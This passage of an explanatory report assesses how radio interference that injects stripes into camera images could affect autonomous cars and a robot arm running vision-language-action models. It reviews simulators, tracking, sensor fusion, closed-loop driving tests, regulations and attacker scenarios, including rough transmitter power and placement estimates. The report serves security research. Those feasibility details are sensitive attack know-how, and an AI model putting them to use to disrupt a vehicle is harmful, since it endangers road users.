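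The same value determines which model has the smaller average loss across the weather categories under moderate attack. With 0.575, the loss is 38.6% for HybridNets and 39.1% for A-YOLOM, but with 0.475, the loss for HybridNets would be 41.2%.

Drivable area segmentation performed slightly worse in snow than in any other weather at all three severity levels.

### How well the simulation matches real attacks

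Liao and colleagues tested their program on the 100 COCO pictures used for the 300 physical attack images. For each physical attack image, they made a simulated one with the same number of stripes in the same places. They then ran 12 detectors on both sets and calculated how much each detector's score fell.

The losses grew with the number of stripes in both sets. The researchers also compared the average losses with a t-test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The p-values ranged from 0.373 to 0.950 across three versions of the score and three severity levels. All nine are above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers concluded that the simulated images don't differ significantly from real ones.

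A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. The two sets could still have different effects, because a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose real attacks lowered the 12 detectors' scores by 10 points on average and simulated attacks lowered them by 7, with a standard deviation of 5 points among the detectors in each set. An ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.16, so the simulation would pass even though it understated the damage by 30%.

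An equivalence test would be more informative. The researchers would decide in advance how large a difference they could accept, perhaps 2 points, and test whether the true difference was smaller. They could also compare the real and simulated losses for each detector, which would remove the variation among detectors.

The validation used everyday scenes from COCO, and its 12 detectors did not include the main study's three driving models. It covered only object detection, so it provides no evidence about the simulated results for drivable area segmentation. It is reasonable evidence that the program reproduces the general trend, but weaker evidence for the exact losses on BDD100K.

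### What the driving scores leave out

The three models combine cars, buses, trucks and trains into a single "vehicle" class, so the study can't show whether an attack makes a model mistake a truck for a car. It also contains no results for pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or signs. Pedestrians are narrower than cars and often appear smaller, so the vehicle results may not apply to them.

The number of stripes is also an imperfect measure of severity. Liao and colleagues don't report how tall the stripes in their driving pictures were. If the edges of the stripes fall at random heights, adding stripes barely increases the area with false colours. Three stripes have six edges, which divide the picture into seven bands. Three of these bands have false colours, and on average they cover 3/7 of the picture, or 43%. With 15 stripes, the average share is 15/31, or 48%.

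In a picture 720 rows high, the bands narrow from about 103 rows at the mild level to 23 at the severe level. A car 60 rows high would often fit inside one band at the mild level, but two or three band edges would typically cut across it at the severe level. The steep fall in detection scores may therefore come more from broken outlines than from a larger area of false colour. Fifteen thin stripes at the top of the picture would still count as severe even if they covered only sky.

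The study calls an attack "severe" if the image has at least 13 stripes, whether or not an attacker could produce that many in a passing car's camera. The severity levels don't correspond to any distance or transmitter power on a road. The 300 real images came from a laboratory where the antenna was right beside the camera cable.

Finally, the models processed each picture separately. A car receives continuous video, and its software can use earlier frames to keep track of a vehicle that disappears briefly. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* tested simulated stripes on five trackers that store information about each object from frame to frame. On public videos of pedestrians, the stripes lowered the trackers' HOTA scores by about 6 to 16 points. HOTA runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities apart.

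MOTR, the tracker with the largest loss, still found most of the people it had found before. Its detection score fell from 49.9 to 47.9, but its score for linking the same person across frames fell from 70.4 to 39.4. In one example, it had still not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the attack, so memory can prolong errors as well as correct them.

These results assume a much more capable attacker than the random stripes do. An optimiser with access to the tracker's internal calculations chose up to 20 stripes to cause as much damage as possible. It needed about 3 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second would capture 90 frames.

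### A simulator that deletes rows

The simulator of Zhang, Cheung and colleagues follows the physical process more closely. It first uses a neural network, CycleISP, to estimate the raw sensor data behind a finished picture. It then deletes the chosen rows, moves the remaining ones up, fills the gap at the bottom and reconstructs the colours from the altered raw data. The researchers first described the simulator in 2024 and built it partly to produce training pictures for more robust models.

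| | Liao and colleagues | Zhang, Cheung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Finished colour picture | Raw data, estimated if necessary |
| How a stripe arises | Program exchanges colour values | Program deletes rows and reconstructs the colours |
| Objects below a lost row | Stay in place | Move up |
| Bottom of the picture | Unchanged | Filled with other rows |
| Random noise from interference | Left out | Left out |

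Lost rows can move an object so far that its box no longer counts as correct. Fifteen stripes require about 30 lost rows. If a car near the bottom of a picture is 60 rows high and moves up by 30, its old and new positions share 30 rows out of a combined 90, an IoU of only 0.33. Liao and colleagues' program can't produce this error because it deletes no rows. The effect is smaller in a picture with more rows, because 30 rows are a smaller share of its height.

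In the 2024 version, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues added between 1 and 20 stripes at random positions and tested models for five tasks. Losses were largest, at up to 53%, for object detection and instance segmentation, which traces the outline of each object. Image classification, which assigns one label to the whole picture, lost 16% to 31%. Face recognition was less affected, and the most recent of its three models, AdaFace, lost only 6%.

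Depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is, was very robust on KITTI, a public driving dataset. This result is relevant to cars that judge distance by camera, but it was measured by structural similarity, which compares depth maps as a whole. The score might barely change if a model missed one distant car.

The researchers attribute the larger losses in detection and segmentation to the difficulty of those tasks, which require a model to locate objects as well as recognise them. The shifted rows probably contribute too, because a detector's box must overlap the object's true position, whereas a classifier can give the right label wherever the object is.

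The maximum loss of 53% is compatible with the losses of 56% to 71% that Liao and colleagues found under severe attack, although the two results come from different models and pictures. The 53% loss is lower, but it comes from pictures with 1 to 20 stripes, while their severe level starts at 13.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues describe their simulated pictures as "statistically indistinguishable" from real attacks because their t-tests found no significant difference. In the 2024 version, the p-values were between 0.465 and 0.998 for object detection and between 0.472 and 0.620 for instance segmentation. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish equivalence.

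Their pixel comparison is better evidence, but it also shows a weakness. Before colour reconstruction, the simulated pictures closely matched the attacked ones. After reconstruction, their similarity score was 0.80, compared with 0.87 for two normal photographs and 0.67 for pictures with randomly chosen rows deleted. The researchers attribute the gap to noise from the attack, which reconstruction turns into coloured dots. The match worsened as the number of stripes increased.

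In 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues identified these noisy dots and lost rows as the two main effects of an attack on an image sensor. Both simulators leave out the dots, so strong interference may do more damage than the simulations show. Adding measured noise to the simulated pictures and running the detectors again would show how much difference the dots make.

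## From a wrong picture to a driving error

Missing a car in one frame does not by itself cause a crash. The driving software also follows objects from frame to frame, may compare them with lidar or radar data, and plans with some margin for error. These stages keep some mistakes from affecting the driving, pass others on, and occasionally prolong them. The effect of an error depends largely on how long it lasts and how fast the autonomous vehicle is moving.

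### How long an obstacle must stay hidden

A car travels 13.9 metres per second at 50 km/h and 27.8 metres per second at 100 km/h. If its camera takes 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.7 metres between frames at 50 km/h and 1.4 metres at 100 km/h. One missed frame therefore matters little unless the obstacle is already very close.

The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops a car in 16 metres from 50 km/h and in 64 metres from 100 km/h. Suppose a detector would normally find a stationary car 40 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the car can travel another 24 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before it must brake. If interference hides the obstacle for less than 1.7 seconds, the car brakes late but still stops. If the obstacle stays hidden for 2.7 seconds, the car starts to brake with only 2 metres left and hits it at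 about 46 km/h.

In this example, the obstacle has to stay hidden for more than 34 frames in a row to cause a collision. A false obstacle can take effect much sooner, because the car may brake as soon as its software accepts the object as real.

### Tracking absorbs short gaps

A tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into one object and predicts where that object will be next. It usually accepts a new object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops an object only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives these thresholds as 4 and 6 frames for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A tracker from a research paper also needs 4 frames to accept an object but waits 40 before dropping it.

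At 20 frames per second, Apollo's setting bridges gaps of up to about 0.3 seconds, and the longer one bridges gaps of up to about 2 seconds. If an attack hides a car with an independent 80% chance in each frame, the chance of six misses in a row is 26%, and the chance of 40 in a row is about 1 in 7,500. Real errors are correlated across frames, which makes long gaps more likely. For example, a stripe that stays in the same part of the picture can hide the same car for many frames.

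Once the tracker has dropped an object, it needs four consecutive detections to accept it again, and a detector that finds the object in only one frame out of five will rarely provide them. Although this threshold makes it harder to recover a real object, it helps against false ones. Untimed stripes may create a false pedestrian on the left in one frame and a false truck on the right in the next, and a tracker should discard both.

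### Missed stop signs that did not cause violations

To find out whether detection errors lead to driving errors, Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They measured how often four detectors recognised the signs at each distance, then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a brake controller. The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, but at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h) the simulated car never crossed the stop line, because it was always tracking the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance.

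The detector scores were also misleading. The most successful attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2 across all distances. But YOLOv2 couldn't detect even a normal stop sign beyond 20 metres, so every frame from further away counted as a success for the attack. A normal sign would score 66.4% by the same calculation.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at distances where the car still had time to stop. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned pattern caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and 100% at 35, up from zero. At 25 miles per hour, it caused violations in only 10% of runs, even after a further change to the pattern. A faster car has to brake farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and the attack works better.

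In a related test, an existing pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt, used without redesign, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs. Tracking and planning therefore don't always compensate for a detection error, and the reassuring result for the original stop signs doesn't apply generally.

The reasoning about distance also applies to radio attacks, because a missed object matters most between the point where the car could first see it and the point where it must brake. The violation rates don't apply, because a stripe doesn't follow the sign through the picture as a printed pattern does. The simulator also dropped detections at random, which breaks up the long runs of missed detections that a steady stripe could cause.

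### Sign memory makes hiding harder

Some cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than a tracker would. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) displayed a sign in front of four stationary production cars for 1 to 3 seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove each car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial and cleared it only after passing that place.

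This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign with an independent 80% chance each time. The attack has to work all five times, so it succeeds in 33% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign with a 20% chance each time has to work only once in the five, so it succeeds in 67%.

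The researchers also tested 30 combinations of car, sign and printed attack pattern. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign in all three trials. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, the attack worked every time. These figures can't be used to estimate the success of radio attacks, because the printed patterns were designed against publicly available detectors and often did not work on the cars' own software, whereas interference damages the picture whatever software reads it. The tests also ran at 5 miles per hour and checked whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car obeyed it.

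Memory helps with signs because they stay where they are. A car can't rely on it in the same way for a pedestrian, who moves, or for a traffic light, which changes. If interference makes a red light look green, a car that saw the light as green ten seconds earlier could even be more likely to accept the error.

### What lidar and radar can correct

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla's cars rely on cameras. A car with lidar can still measure the shape and distance of a truck that has vanished from the camera image. Radar can also detect the truck and measure its speed, but gives less detail about its shape.

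Whether the extra sensors correct the error depends on how the software combines them. If it accepts an object that any one sensor reports, it can still detect an object the camera misses, but it also accepts a false object from the camera. If it requires two sensors to agree, it rejects the false object but may also reject a real one that the camera missed. Many systems weigh the evidence instead, often inside a neural network, so engineers can't predict the result from the list of sensors alone.

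Lidar and radar also can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green, so fusing their data with the camera's protects better against a truck the camera misses than against a light it misreads.

The other sensors may also be vulnerable to interference. *EMI-LiDAR* (2023) describes an attack on the circuits that time a lidar's returning laser pulses. The interference made perception software miss objects, misclassify them and report objects that did not exist. The classification rate fell below 50% in tests on three perception systems, including Apollo's. The study also examined two models that combine lidar with camera images.

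*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) distinguishes interference that directly disturbs the signal from a lidar's light detector from interference that affects a supporting part, such as a temperature sensor. In the second case, the lidar's fault detection may treat the data as invalid or shut the lidar down. The car can recognize a shutdown as a fault, but a plausible set of false points gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

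These results are evidence against treating lidar as a guaranteed backup, but they do not show that one transmitter could disable a car's camera and lidar together. The two sensors have different circuits and would probably respond to different signals, and a robotaxi has several of each in different places.

### When the road itself looks wrong

The planner also needs information about where the car can drive. Liao and colleagues show two cases in which simulated stripes changed the area that the model marked as drivable in a way that could lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. The model marked an oncoming lane as drivable in one case and stopped marking much of the road as drivable in the other.

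The two errors would affect a planner differently. A smaller drivable area would probably make the car slow down or stop, which is a hazard mainly for the traffic behind it. An oncoming lane wrongly classified as drivable has no effect as long as the car stays on its route. It becomes dangerous if the planner treats the lane as free when routing around an obstacle, such as a parked van. A stored map that marks the direction of each lane could prevent this, and so could detecting the oncoming traffic, unless the stripes hide that traffic too.

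Liao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a model's output. In the oncoming-lane case, the influence shifted towards the wrong areas. In the other case, the correct areas lost influence even under a mild attack, but the map became more like the original as the attack grew stronger. The researchers speculate that a stronger attack disturbs several parts of the network at once and that the effects partly cancel out.

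A simpler explanation may be that the stripes fell in different places at each severity level, and the mild attack happened to cover a more important part of the road. Repeating the test with stripes added one at a time, without moving the earlier ones, would help distinguish the two explanations. A heat map shows only which regions influenced the output, not why.

The researchers selected these pictures to illustrate possible risks. They did not measure how often either error occurs or have a planner drive a route using the results. The cases are evidence that a segmentation model can make such mistakes, but not that a car would enter the oncoming lane.

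### False obstacles and emergency braking

An emergency brake has to react quickly, which leaves little time to check whether an obstacle is real. At 50 km/h, a car reaches an object 15 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds and needs 16 metres to stop. If the software waits for more evidence, it risks a collision with a real obstacle.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing an object's position in two pictures. A simple repeating pattern can make the software match the wrong parts of the pictures. With one commercial camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. They also demonstrated the attack in a simulator at up to 40 km/h,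 a speed at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second.

The result is good evidence that a brief camera error can lead to braking, but it does not show that half a second of coloured stripes would do the same. The repeating pattern makes a real obstacle appear at a consistent false distance, while stripes change colours and move parts of the picture. If interference removed rows from only one image of a stereo pair, the software might compare mismatched rows. That could produce false distances, but they might be too erratic for the car to treat as an obstacle.

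Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling one second apart at 50 km/h, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the second car needs a gap of 20.8 metres but has only 13.9, so it hits the first. If the false obstacle disappears quickly and the first car releases its brakes, the second driver may have enough room.

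### A simulated drive with coloured stripes

A closed-loop test can capture effects that a test on a fixed set of images can't. When a corrupted image makes a car steer or brake wrongly, the car ends up in a different place, so its next image changes too. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, describes how errors can grow through this feedback.

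No published test appears to measure how a real car moves while radio interference corrupts its camera images. The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*. They used Liao and colleagues' program to add stripes to the camera images of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the widely used driving simulator CARLA. Both systems combine cameras with lidar and use neural networks to compute a path. The researchers left the lidar data unchanged.

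Each system drove a 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, with stripes in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle, for example, and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Severity of stripes | Frames attacked | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
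|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Low | Every frame | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| Low | Every 4th | 13.0 | 100 |
| Low | Every 11th | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Medium | Every frame | 69.9 | 100 |
| Medium | Every 4th | 100 | 42.0 |
| Medium | Every 11th | 21.6 | 70.0 |
| High | Every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| High | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| High | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Transfuser's score of 13.0 under low severity is more worrying than its 0.3, the lowest score. It scored 13.0 because it finished the route with a penalty factor of 0.1296, which corresponds to four collisions with other vehicles. It scored 0.3 because something blocked its way after only 0.26% of the route, about 3 metres, and it received no collision penalty.

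The scores don't follow a clear pattern. Transfuser did worse on average under low-severity attacks than under high-severity ones. Interfuser had a perfect score in three of the nine attacked runs but not in the run without an attack, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the results depend on whether a stripe covers something important.

Chance could also explain much of the variation. The results appear to come from a single run per setting, and the researchers note that a slight change in one control command can alter the traffic around the car for the rest of the drive. Judging by the penalty factors, at least one violation occurred in 11 of the 18 attacked runs and in neither of the two normal ones. But if normal runs had violations at the same rate as attacked ones, both would be free of them about 15% of the time.

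The results for every eleventh frame deserve particular caution because a wrong command based on one frame lasts only a twentieth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres. For Transfuser to score 21.6, such brief disturbances would have to cause three collisions. That is possible if the system has no tracker to smooth over a bad frame, but only repeated runs with and without stripes could show that the attack caused the collisions.

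The simulated attack also put stripes in the left, centre and right camera images at once, which a transmitter near a single cable might not achieve. The effect on driving would then depend on which camera the transmitter reached. In *Off the Rails* (2026), digital attacks on one camera at a time lowered driving planners' scores by 47% to 74% when they targeted the front camera and by 7% to 51% when they targeted a side camera. Those image changes were designed to cause maximum harm, so the sizes of the drops don't apply to stripes, but the front camera would probably still matter more than the side cameras.

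Interference might also stop the video entirely, because some automotive receivers cut it off by default after a transmission error. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) mentions a benchmark, Bench2Drive-Robust, that tests closed-loop driving when camera streams fail. Such tests could show how a car responds to missing pictures, whatever the cause.

### Real interference on a robot arm

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested real electromagnetic interference in a closed loop, but on a robot arm rather than a car. They attacked four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some newer driving systems use models of this kind.

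The researchers first simulated the attacks, then disturbed the cameras of a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down. One attack produced coloured stripes. The other, which they call truncation, removed part of the picture and filled the gap with rows from elsewhere, like the stitched frames described earlier. The simulation results in the table are averages over four sets of tasks at the strongest setting.

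| Model | Simulation, normal | Simulation, stripes | Simulation, truncation | Real arm, normal | Real arm, stripes | Real arm, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 46% | 2% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 96% | 66% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 94% | 93% | 76% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 86% | 84% | 76% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

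For these two attacks, the real results did not match the simulation, although Lu and colleagues report that the two agreed closely. In simulation, stripes barely affected three of the four models, but on the real arm, two of those three failed every time. The real task was different, and the researchers had adapted the models to it with only an hour of recorded movements, which may have made them more fragile. The real interference may also have done more to the pictures than add stripes.

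Truncation did more damage than stripes to every model in the simulation, but the program that made the stripes for the CARLA driving test doesn't shift any rows. The test's scores could therefore understate the effect of real interference, even if chance exaggerated some of the differences between runs.

The robot arm sometimes dropped objects, hit its surroundings or picked up the wrong item, so corrupted camera images can lead to physical errors as well as wrong labels. We can infer little about cars from its failure rates, because the arm worked at a table, with no lidar and no separate emergency brake. A comparable driving test could use a car on a closed track or its camera system in a laboratory rig, connect the real camera link to the full driving software, and repeat each run many times with the interference on and off.

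## How realistic an attack on a car in traffic is

To make a car drive wrongly, an attacker has to get enough radio energy into its camera wiring for long enough. The attacker could hide a transmitter on a parked car, set one up beside the road or carry one in another vehicle. The table compares these three situations. Its power figures are extrapolated from the earlier estimate for an exposed hobby camera and could be wrong by a large factor.

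| | Device at the camera | Roadside transmitter | Transmitter in another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the car | Brief contact while it is unattended | None | None |
| Distance | A few centimetres | About 10 metres | About 3 metres |
| Power, by the inverse-square law | A few watts or less | About 13 kilowatts | About 1.2 kilowatts |
| Time within range | The whole drive | A second or two | As long as the vehicles stay together |
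| Tested on a camera | Yes, on a dashboard camera | Not at this distance | Not at this distance |

### A device hidden on a parked car

Jiang, Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera's model and may have practised on a similar one, but can't open the target camera or see its pictures during the attack. In their scenario, the attacker enters the car while it is being washed or repaired, sticks a small transmitter next to the camera, and later switches the transmitter on remotely.

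The researchers built such a transmitter for less than $40. It is under 15 centimetres long and 6 centimetres wide, runs on a battery and takes commands over Bluetooth. The price doesn't include the laboratory instruments they used in most of their other experiments.

In the vehicle trial described earlier, this device was attached to a dashboard camera and made Faster R-CNN miss, invent and mislabel objects. The paper shows six examples, two for each kind of error. Its main text doesn't report the success rate, the number of pictures or whether the vehicle was moving. The detector didn't control the vehicle, so the trial measured the attack's effect on recognition, not on driving.

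This is good evidence that a cheap device can corrupt a dashboard camera's pictures from very close by, but weaker evidence that an attacker could choose the errors. In the laboratory, the researchers used the camera's radio emissions to position the stripes, but they don't mention a receiver for those emissions in the small device. Without one, the device couldn't hold a stripe in a chosen place, though it can send pulses at fixed intervals.

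An attacker who can touch the camera could simply cover the lens, but the car may detect that before it sets off. A transmitter can stay off until the car is in traffic. However, the device remains on the car, where a driver, a cleaner or a crash investigator could find it.

### A transmitter at the roadside

In the researchers' second scenario, the attacker hides the equipment in a backpack or handbag and walks past the camera. This method suits a security camera on a wall better than a camera on a car in traffic, because the car passes quickly and at a greater distance.

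If a roadside transmitter could disturb a camera up to 10 metres away, a car whose camera passed 3 metres from it would be within range for about 19 metres of road, or 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. In the earlier example of a stationary obstacle, interference had to hide the obstacle for more than 1.7 seconds at that speed to cause a collision, so even this transmitter would not disturb the camera for long enough. It would also have to stand at the right distance before the obstacle.

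A shorter disturbance could still be dangerous if a pedestrian stepped into the road at that moment or if a false obstacle made the car brake. A car waiting at a junction would be exposed for longer than a moving one, and it could set off if it misread the traffic light.

The attacker would need far more power than the camera experiments used. Jiang, Ji and colleagues also consider a directional signal necessary to avoid disturbing other electronics nearby. A narrow beam would have to follow the car, and the constantly changing distance and angle would make it much harder to produce a particular error.

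### A transmitter in another vehicle

A vehicle in the next lane can stay beside its target, so its signal could last much longer than one from the roadside. It is also closer, which lowers the estimated power needed to about 1.2 kilowatts.

That is still hundreds of times the power used in the laboratory, although a vehicle can carry larger equipment than a person. The metal bodies of both cars may block part of the signal, depending on where the antenna and the camera are. To control the stripes, the attacker would also have to detect the camera's faint emissions from several metres away, among those from the other electronics in both cars.

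An attacker driving alongside a robotaxi would be easier to identify than one who left a device behind. A robotaxi has cameras on every side, and interfering with one might not stop the others from recording the attacker's vehicle.

No published experiment appears to have tested this attack on a car's camera from another vehicle. Researchers could run a first test without traffic by placing the antenna beside a stationary car in a shielded hall and measuring the voltage that reaches the camera link.

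### How the tested cameras differ from production cameras

Of the eight systems that Jiang, Ji and colleagues attacked, the two dashboard cameras are the most like a car's built-in camera because they are sealed products made for use in vehicles. However, their sensor and processor share a small housing, while many built-in cameras send their pictures through several metres of coaxial cable to a central computer. Dashboard cameras are a better comparison for some front driver-assistance cameras, which contain their own processor.

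Many carmakers also require camera links to work without errors under radiated interference, and even during electrostatic discharges to the cables and connectors, according to an October 2024 application note from Texas Instruments. Consumer cameras don't usually have to meet this standard. But the note is a supplier's account of its customers' requirements for ordinary disturbances, so it doesn't show how a link would respond to an attack.

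At least one carmaker tests for the kinds of fault that interference causes. In *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (2026), Rai, an engineering manager at General Motors, describes a device that replaces a camera and sends video with deliberate errors. It can drop or shorten rows, corrupt checksums, leave out the marker at the end of a frame or freeze the picture. Engineers can repeat the same fault in the same frame and see how the car's computer responds.

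Like the corrupted-row check suggested earlier, this device can show whether a production system turns lost rows into coloured stripes, but not how much radio energy it takes to make a camera lose a row. Rai presents it as a way to find rare faults and doesn't mention attacks. The article doesn't report how General Motors' cameras responded.

In *Investigating Electromagnetic Interference Induced Risks for Autonomous Driving*, Brandt, Fisahn and colleagues (2024) exposed two real car parts, an acceleration sensor and an electronic power steering unit, to much stronger fields. They used high-power pulses lasting a few billionths of a second or somewhat longer. The sensor showed no errors even at 180,000 volts per metre.

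The steering unit failed more severely as the pulses became stronger or more frequent. At the highest levels it switched to an emergency mode that still let a driver steer, and it worked normally again after a manual reset. The researchers tested one of the pulse sources at 5, 3 and 1 metres from the unit, which went straight from no errors to the emergency mode as the source came closer.

These results show that car parts can differ greatly in their resistance to interference, and that a strong source can disturb at least one of them without touching it. They can't be used to calculate the range of a camera attack, because the researchers tested each part on its own rather than in a car, and a very short pulse affects a circuit differently from a continuous signal. The emergency mode also relies on a human driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have.

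No published study appears to report how radio interference aimed at a production car's driving camera affects its pictures. It is therefore unknown how well these cameras would resist a deliberate attack.

### What vehicle immunity tests measure

A new car model must pass a test of its resistance to radio signals before the carmaker can sell it in the many countries that apply UN vehicle rules. The test is part of *UN Regulation No. 10* (2019), which covers electromagnetic compatibility and has been amended several times.

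Interference Technology's *UNECE Regulation 10 Vehicle Radiated Emissions Immunity Testing* describes the 2010s version of the test. The car's wheels turn at 50 km/h on a rolling road while an antenna at least 2 metres away steps through frequencies from 20 to 2,000 MHz. The field must reach 30 volts per metre over more than 90% of this range and never fall below 25. The laboratory calibrates the field at a point 1 metre above the ground and 1 metre behind the front axle, so cameras at the sides and rear may receive a different field.

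For a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions, the field strength at a distance d, in metres, is roughly

E = √(30P) / d

where P is the power in watts and E is in volts per metre. A field of 30 volts per metre takes 120 watts at 2 metres and 3,000 watts at 10 metres. An antenna that concentrates its signal needs less. If the camera link works without errors in this test, that is some reassurance about a distant transmitter.

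The test is much less reassuring about a device on the camera. At 5 centimetres, the formula gives about 190 volts per metre for a 3-watt transmitter, more than six times the test level. The formula is unreliable so close to an antenna, but it shows how a small device can produce a stronger field in one spot than the test applies to the car.

The signals also differ, because the test imitates ordinary radio and mobile phone transmissions, while an attacker can look for the signal to which a particular camera is most sensitive. In their survey, Jiang, Long and colleagues describe EMC engineering as a compromise between cost, size, performance and regulation, which leaves some parts of a circuit less protected than others. They reject the idea that these attacks succeed only because the devices are badly designed.

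A car could also pass the test with a few stripes in its camera image if the functions being checked still worked. In the version that Interference Technology describes, the minimum requirements cover functions such as speed, lights, indicators and the horn. The manufacturer and the testing body agree in advance on the criteria for other safety functions, such as steering by a lane departure system.

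In November 2024, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments that update the electromagnetic immunity requirements and address automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026), would add the performance of an automated driving system's sensors to the functions tested and set test conditions for a car that is driving itself. This would make it much harder for a car to pass with a corrupted camera image.

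The rule for automated lane keeping already requires that electric and magnetic fields not impair the system, and manufacturers show this by meeting UN Regulation No. 10 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2024). The test they must pass was designed for ordinary interference.

The ISO 11452 series covers components rather than whole vehicles, so a supplier can use it to test a camera and its cable before a carmaker installs them. The carmaker and supplier usually agree on the field strength, which can be higher than in the vehicle test. Like the vehicle test, component tests check for failures under a standard set of signals rather than under the worst signal an attacker could devise.

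Both kinds of test normally use new parts. Electronic Design's *EMC Testing* reports that aged or stressed cables let in 20 to 30 decibels more noise than new ones, or roughly 10 to 30 times as much. In the worst case, an old cable could pick up as much interference in a field of 1 volt per metre as a new one does at 30. The article adds that ageing hasn't been a serious problem so far, partly because most camera links on the road carry relatively little data. Ageing may matter more as carmakers install faster links.

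### What cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each vehicle type, reduce those they identify and watch for attacks after the cars are sold. Its annex lists threats that include interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and its example of manipulation is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. A radio attack on a camera works on a similar principle, so carmakers have good reason to include it in their risk assessments.

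The regulation doesn't set a field strength that a camera must withstand or prescribe a test for radio attacks, so two manufacturers could assess the same threat, reach different conclusions and both comply.

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that many carmakers use to meet the regulation, describes how to make such an assessment by combining the harm an attack could cause with how feasible it is. Engineers can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and opportunity an attacker needs. A hidden device rates as easy on equipment but difficult on opportunity, because someone has to reach the camera unnoticed. A roadside transmitter has the easier opportunity rating, but its equipment rates as difficult.

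A manufacturer could reasonably rate both attacks as unlikely at present, but it would be guessing about range and shielding, because no one has published measurements on production cameras. The obligation to keep monitoring therefore matters, since a new result could change the rating of cars already on the road.

### The incident record

Jiang, Long and colleagues write that reported and suspected electromagnetic attacks on electronic systems have increased rapidly in recent years, but their survey includes no attack on a car's camera in traffic. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the survey covers research papers rather than accident reports or police records.

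Such an attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Radio interference leaves no mark on the camera, and the pictures return to normal once the transmitter is off. Investigators would need stored images or a log of transmission errors from the seconds before a crash. Even a striped picture wouldn't prove an attack, since accidental interference or a loose connector can cause similar faults.

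### Why researchers disagree about the threat

Liao and colleagues call signal injection an "emerging and concerning threat" to autonomous vehicles. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) goes further, warning of catastrophic consequences and billions of vulnerable systems. It says earlier studies showed that the attack can make a vehicle's perception miss obstacles, "leading to fatal collisions". The studies it cites do show detectors missing objects, but none involved a collision or the built-in camera of a self-driving car.

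*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024) makes a better argument for concern, which is that more people might be able to misuse a radio signal than a laser or ultrasound, because those must be aimed precisely at the camera. This argument holds for random stripes but not for errors that an attacker chooses. The paper also acknowledges that building the equipment and carrying out practical attacks is complex enough to hold back researchers who want to test their own systems. Many attackers would face the same difficulty.

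Jiang, Long and colleagues are more cautious in their survey. They found that researchers most often attack household devices, which are easy to obtain and study. Autonomous vehicles have attracted attention because an attack could cause serious harm, but the survey describes them as generally harder targets because attackers have less access to them and it is difficult to inject a well-timed signal into something that moves. This judgement carries some weight because several of the researchers, including the first author, also developed the *GlitchHiker* attack.

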